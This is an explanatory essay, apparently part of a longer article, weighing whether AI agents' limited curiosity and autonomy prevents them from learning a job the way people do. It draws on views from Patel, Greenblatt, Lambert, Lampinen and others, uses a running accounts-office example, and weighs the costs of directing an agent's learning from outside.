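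This is a strong objection to the idea that learning a job requires a love of learning. But she still chooses her questions for what they will teach her, so it doesn't refute the premise that a worker has to choose what to find out. Amayuelas and colleagues would count this as task-driven curiosity if her predictions improved and she remembered what she learned. The premise is therefore true if following a good rule counts as choosing, but unproven if choosing requires an inner drive.

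The procedure's weakness is that it relies on her knowing how likely she is to be wrong. If she were 99.9% sure about the haulier, the expected time lost by not asking would fall to 43 seconds, and she wouldn't ask. General knowledge of bookkeeping could easily make an agent that confident. If the agent were wrong, nothing would visibly fail until an auditor found the mistake.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, has a rather different account of learning. In a reply to Patel, which *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* reproduces, he guesses that people learn on the job mostly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting efficiently. If so, curiosity plays a fairly small part. But people can learn from a mistake this way only after they notice it, and someone has to go looking for mistakes that cause no immediate trouble.

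A procedure can include looking for surprises. The worker could, for example, open ten accounts at random every Friday. If 40 of the office's 2,000 accounts hold some surprise, she will find one about every five weeks. A colleague who also opens ten accounts a week, but has a good sense for what looks odd, might find a surprise in one of every five, or two a week. Both will learn about the office eventually, but he will learn ten times as fast. Much of the benefit of curiosity at work may be this kind of speed, in which case a lack of curiosity would slow learning rather than prevent it.

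*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* recounts Sutskever's story of a man who lost his ability to feel emotions through brain damage, and then spent hours deciding which socks to wear and made bad financial decisions. The story suggests that people need more than procedures, and Sutskever used it to discuss what machine learning might be missing. The article expresses doubt that his account is entirely accurate. Even if it is, the case concerns decisions rather than learning, and it shows at most that people rely on feeling to decide what deserves attention. An AI system might use a calculated estimate instead.

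### How far current systems fall short

There is good evidence that many models of 2025 explored too little unless prompted, but we don't know how far this is true of the best current models. Leading agents of late 2026 explore very well in games that clearly require it. Earlier models often ignored a planted solution they had already seen, and several kept making one potion when they could have learned six, though Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly all the recipes. Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment on the strongest current models. Some agents also hold back because they lack instructions, which could reflect sensible training as much as inability.

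### Supplying the knowledge from outside

The simplest way to make up for an agent's lack of initiative is to write a better prompt, but Patel complained in June 2025 that this hardly worked. He found that when he wrote an essay with a language model, its suggestions were bad for the first few paragraphs and became good once it had seen him rewrite them. It then lost this understanding of his style when the session ended. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that Patel could save a set of such rewrites and load them at the start of every session. Patel also complained that Claude Code would undo an optimisation they had worked out together, because the reason for it had dropped out of a summary. Mowshowitz suggested recording the reason in a code comment, as human programmers do, though he hadn't checked whether this worked.

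Mowshowitz adds that an agent, unlike Patel's saxophone student, can consult millions of words of instructions and build its own tools. These are good replies, but someone still has to know a fact before putting it in a prompt. In the accounts office, the person who opened "suspense 2" has left, and perhaps nobody else realises that the new agent needs to know about it.

A manager can help with this by directing the agent's learning. She can tell the agent to find out what is in the account without knowing herself, and agents explore much better when told to. Many human trainees also learn with someone else deciding what they study each week, so needing such direction doesn't mean that a worker can't learn. But the manager has to notice that there is something to investigate, so the hardest cases are those in which neither she nor the agent suspects anything.

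Engineers can also direct learning, but their time costs more. Patel describes a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or just looks like one. An AI researcher told her that this was a textbook problem and engineers could easily train a model to do it. Patel replies that they would have to build a training process for the way this lab prepares its slides, then another for the lab's next small task. If one process costs £2,000 and saves £10 a day, it takes 200 working days to pay for itself, and the lab may change its methods before then.

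The example is convincing about custom training but less so about instructions, because a biologist might be able to show a capable model a few labelled slides and explain the difference, as she would for a new assistant.

Pooling gives AI systems an advantage that no human workforce has. A thousand copies of an agent could work in a thousand offices and combine what they learned. If one office in a thousand has a particular odd habit, the copies have a $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or 63%, chance of having met it after working in 1,000 offices, and are almost certain to have met it after 10,000. Patel expects diminishing returns, since the millionth consultant agent probably won't see much that the others missed. Another respondent on the Dwarkesh Podcast site accepts this for consulting but argues that many jobs have long tails of rare cases, which an AI would have to handle to replace a worker rather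 than assist one.

No amount of experience pooled from other offices can show an agent which habits a new office has. The pooled data might show that accounts called "suspense" hold card refunds in 60% of offices, but the agent still has to open the new office's account to see what it holds. Pooling can, however, teach an agent which questions tend to be worth asking in a new office, and asking the right questions is much of what a curious employee does. This is the best objection to the idea that nobody can supply self-direction from outside. In principle, developers could use the experience of 10,000 offices to train an agent that explores the next one well without ever choosing its own goals.

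Pooling what separate copies of an AI learn on the job faces practical obstacles. Offices have good reason not to share their ledgers, and the pool will contain bad habits along with good ones. Patel says in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that merging what separate copies have learned may be harder than updating one customer's copy, but that researchers will solve this in time.

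### Three replies to Patel

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that continual learning, as Dwarkesh Patel describes it, doesn't matter for the path AI is on. He thinks researchers will eventually solve it, but in a new type of AI. In the meantime, he expects companies to keep scaling up their present systems and get something "indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". He calls the problem a "nerd snipe", meaning it attracts researchers because it is fascinating, whether or not it needs solving.

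Lambert and Patel disagree partly because they ask different questions. Lambert says that existing AI already counts as artificial general intelligence, and asks whether the lack of continual learning holds back further progress. Patel asks whether AI can do a whole job as well as a person. Both could be right if AI keeps improving rapidly but still needs a human to handle what is specific to each workplace. However, Lambert's prediction that scaling will produce the equivalent of human learning conflicts with Patel's view. Agents with fixed weights do benefit from experience, which supports Lambert, but the best system in *Continual Learning Bench* achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain.

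Greenblatt agrees with Patel that learning on the job is very useful, and that AI is unlikely to automate most office work without further progress. But he objects to the idea that reinforcement learning can't resemble human learning. He thinks AI systems are worse than people at reliably judging whether they did well and at learning a lot from each example. He says these are differences of degree, and that AI is improving at both.

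He also argued that something other than learning usually limits AI. In mid-2025, he wrote that agents couldn't match a person who had three hours for a programming task, mostly because they were bad at acting as agents or generally confused. The three-hour figure is now out of date, since METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours. This weakens his objection, because as other limits disappear, an agent's ignorance of its particular workplace is more likely to be what holds it back.

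Greenblatt's comparison leaves out the choice of what to learn. An agent that judged its work perfectly and learned as much from each example as a person does might still never open "suspense 2", because it would have no result to judge. But his point about degree could apply here too, since an agent can be better or worse at choosing what to investigate.

Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". He compared it with other problems that had turned out easier than expected, but he didn't describe the evidence in the remark Transformer quotes. He also runs a company that would profit from solving the problem. An independent article, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, similarly argues that AI systems already have enormous memories in their weights and contexts, and lack only a way to move information from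 one to the other, which recent research may be close to providing.

The best support for Amodei comes from *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026), by Andrew Lampinen. Developers train a language model in several very different stages. If each stage erased what the model learned in the last, as early experiments with small networks might suggest, training would fail. Lampinen explains that larger models forget less, especially after pretraining. He sees more of a problem in cumulative learning, in which old knowledge speeds up new learning. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, but language models learn a new field less efficiently than their knowledge would lead one to expect. So Amodei may be right that forgetting is manageable, while building on experience remains difficult.

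### Impossible, inefficient or not yet done

Most of the disagreement is about whether people can give an AI system the information it doesn't find for itself. Local information clearly matters in many jobs, and somebody has to choose which of it to look for. How well AI systems make that choice will change with each new model. But even a system that chooses badly could learn a job if people could direct it with little effort. The argument that a lack of curiosity and autonomy blocks human-level learning therefore depends most on the premise that directing such a system takes too much effort.

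An AI system that lacks curiosity and autonomy can still learn at a human level, because managers can order investigations, colleagues can explain habits, and developers can train the system to explore. But this is often expensive. A job may involve hundreds of small facts that change from year to year, and the people who know them have their own work to do. The cost is highest when nobody knows that a fact is missing, because then someone has to pay for a search that may find nothing.

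Storing what the agent learned can be expensive too. Patel calculates that a model like DeepSeek V3 uses its hardware efficiently only when it is producing more than about 2,400 pieces of text at once. A large company might generate that much work for its own version of the model, but a single user with a private set of weights could pay over 100 times as much for the same computation. A small accounts office would face this cost only if it needed to change all the weights, and it could probably manage with notes or a small adapter.

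The evidence doesn't support the claim that human-level learning is impossible for AI, and most people who see a barrier don't say it is. Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", and he and Javed founded a company to build agents that keep learning. Dupoux and colleagues published a design for a system that directs its own learning. In 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn the details of a job as well as a person does. Later that year he wrote that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. Lampinen says a system may not need human-level learning to reach a given goal. For example, a language model may learn a new field less efficiently than a mathematician does and still make discoveries in it.

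Some critics agree with Patel about what is missing but expect it to be solved sooner. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, told him in 2025 that he saw a 50% chance of AI learning on the job as humans do by the end of 2028. He expected AI to become very good at programming first and then speed up the research. Patel finds it "super implausible" that systems without a child's ability to learn could work out how to build that ability. His objection seems hasty, because engineers often build machines that do things they can't do themselves. But Kokotajlo's forecast also depends on AI being good at choosing which research to pursue, which Anthropic considers one of Claude's weaknesses.

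For now, calling the lack of curiosity and autonomy a barrier mostly means that learning without self-direction is inefficient, and that researchers haven't yet built a system that reliably directs its own learning. How much the inefficiency matters depends on how much time the agent saves. If a colleague spends 20 minutes every working day telling an agent things that a curious employee would have found out, that comes to about 80 hours a year. This is a good use of time if the agent saves the office 1,000 hours a year, but not if it saves only 60.
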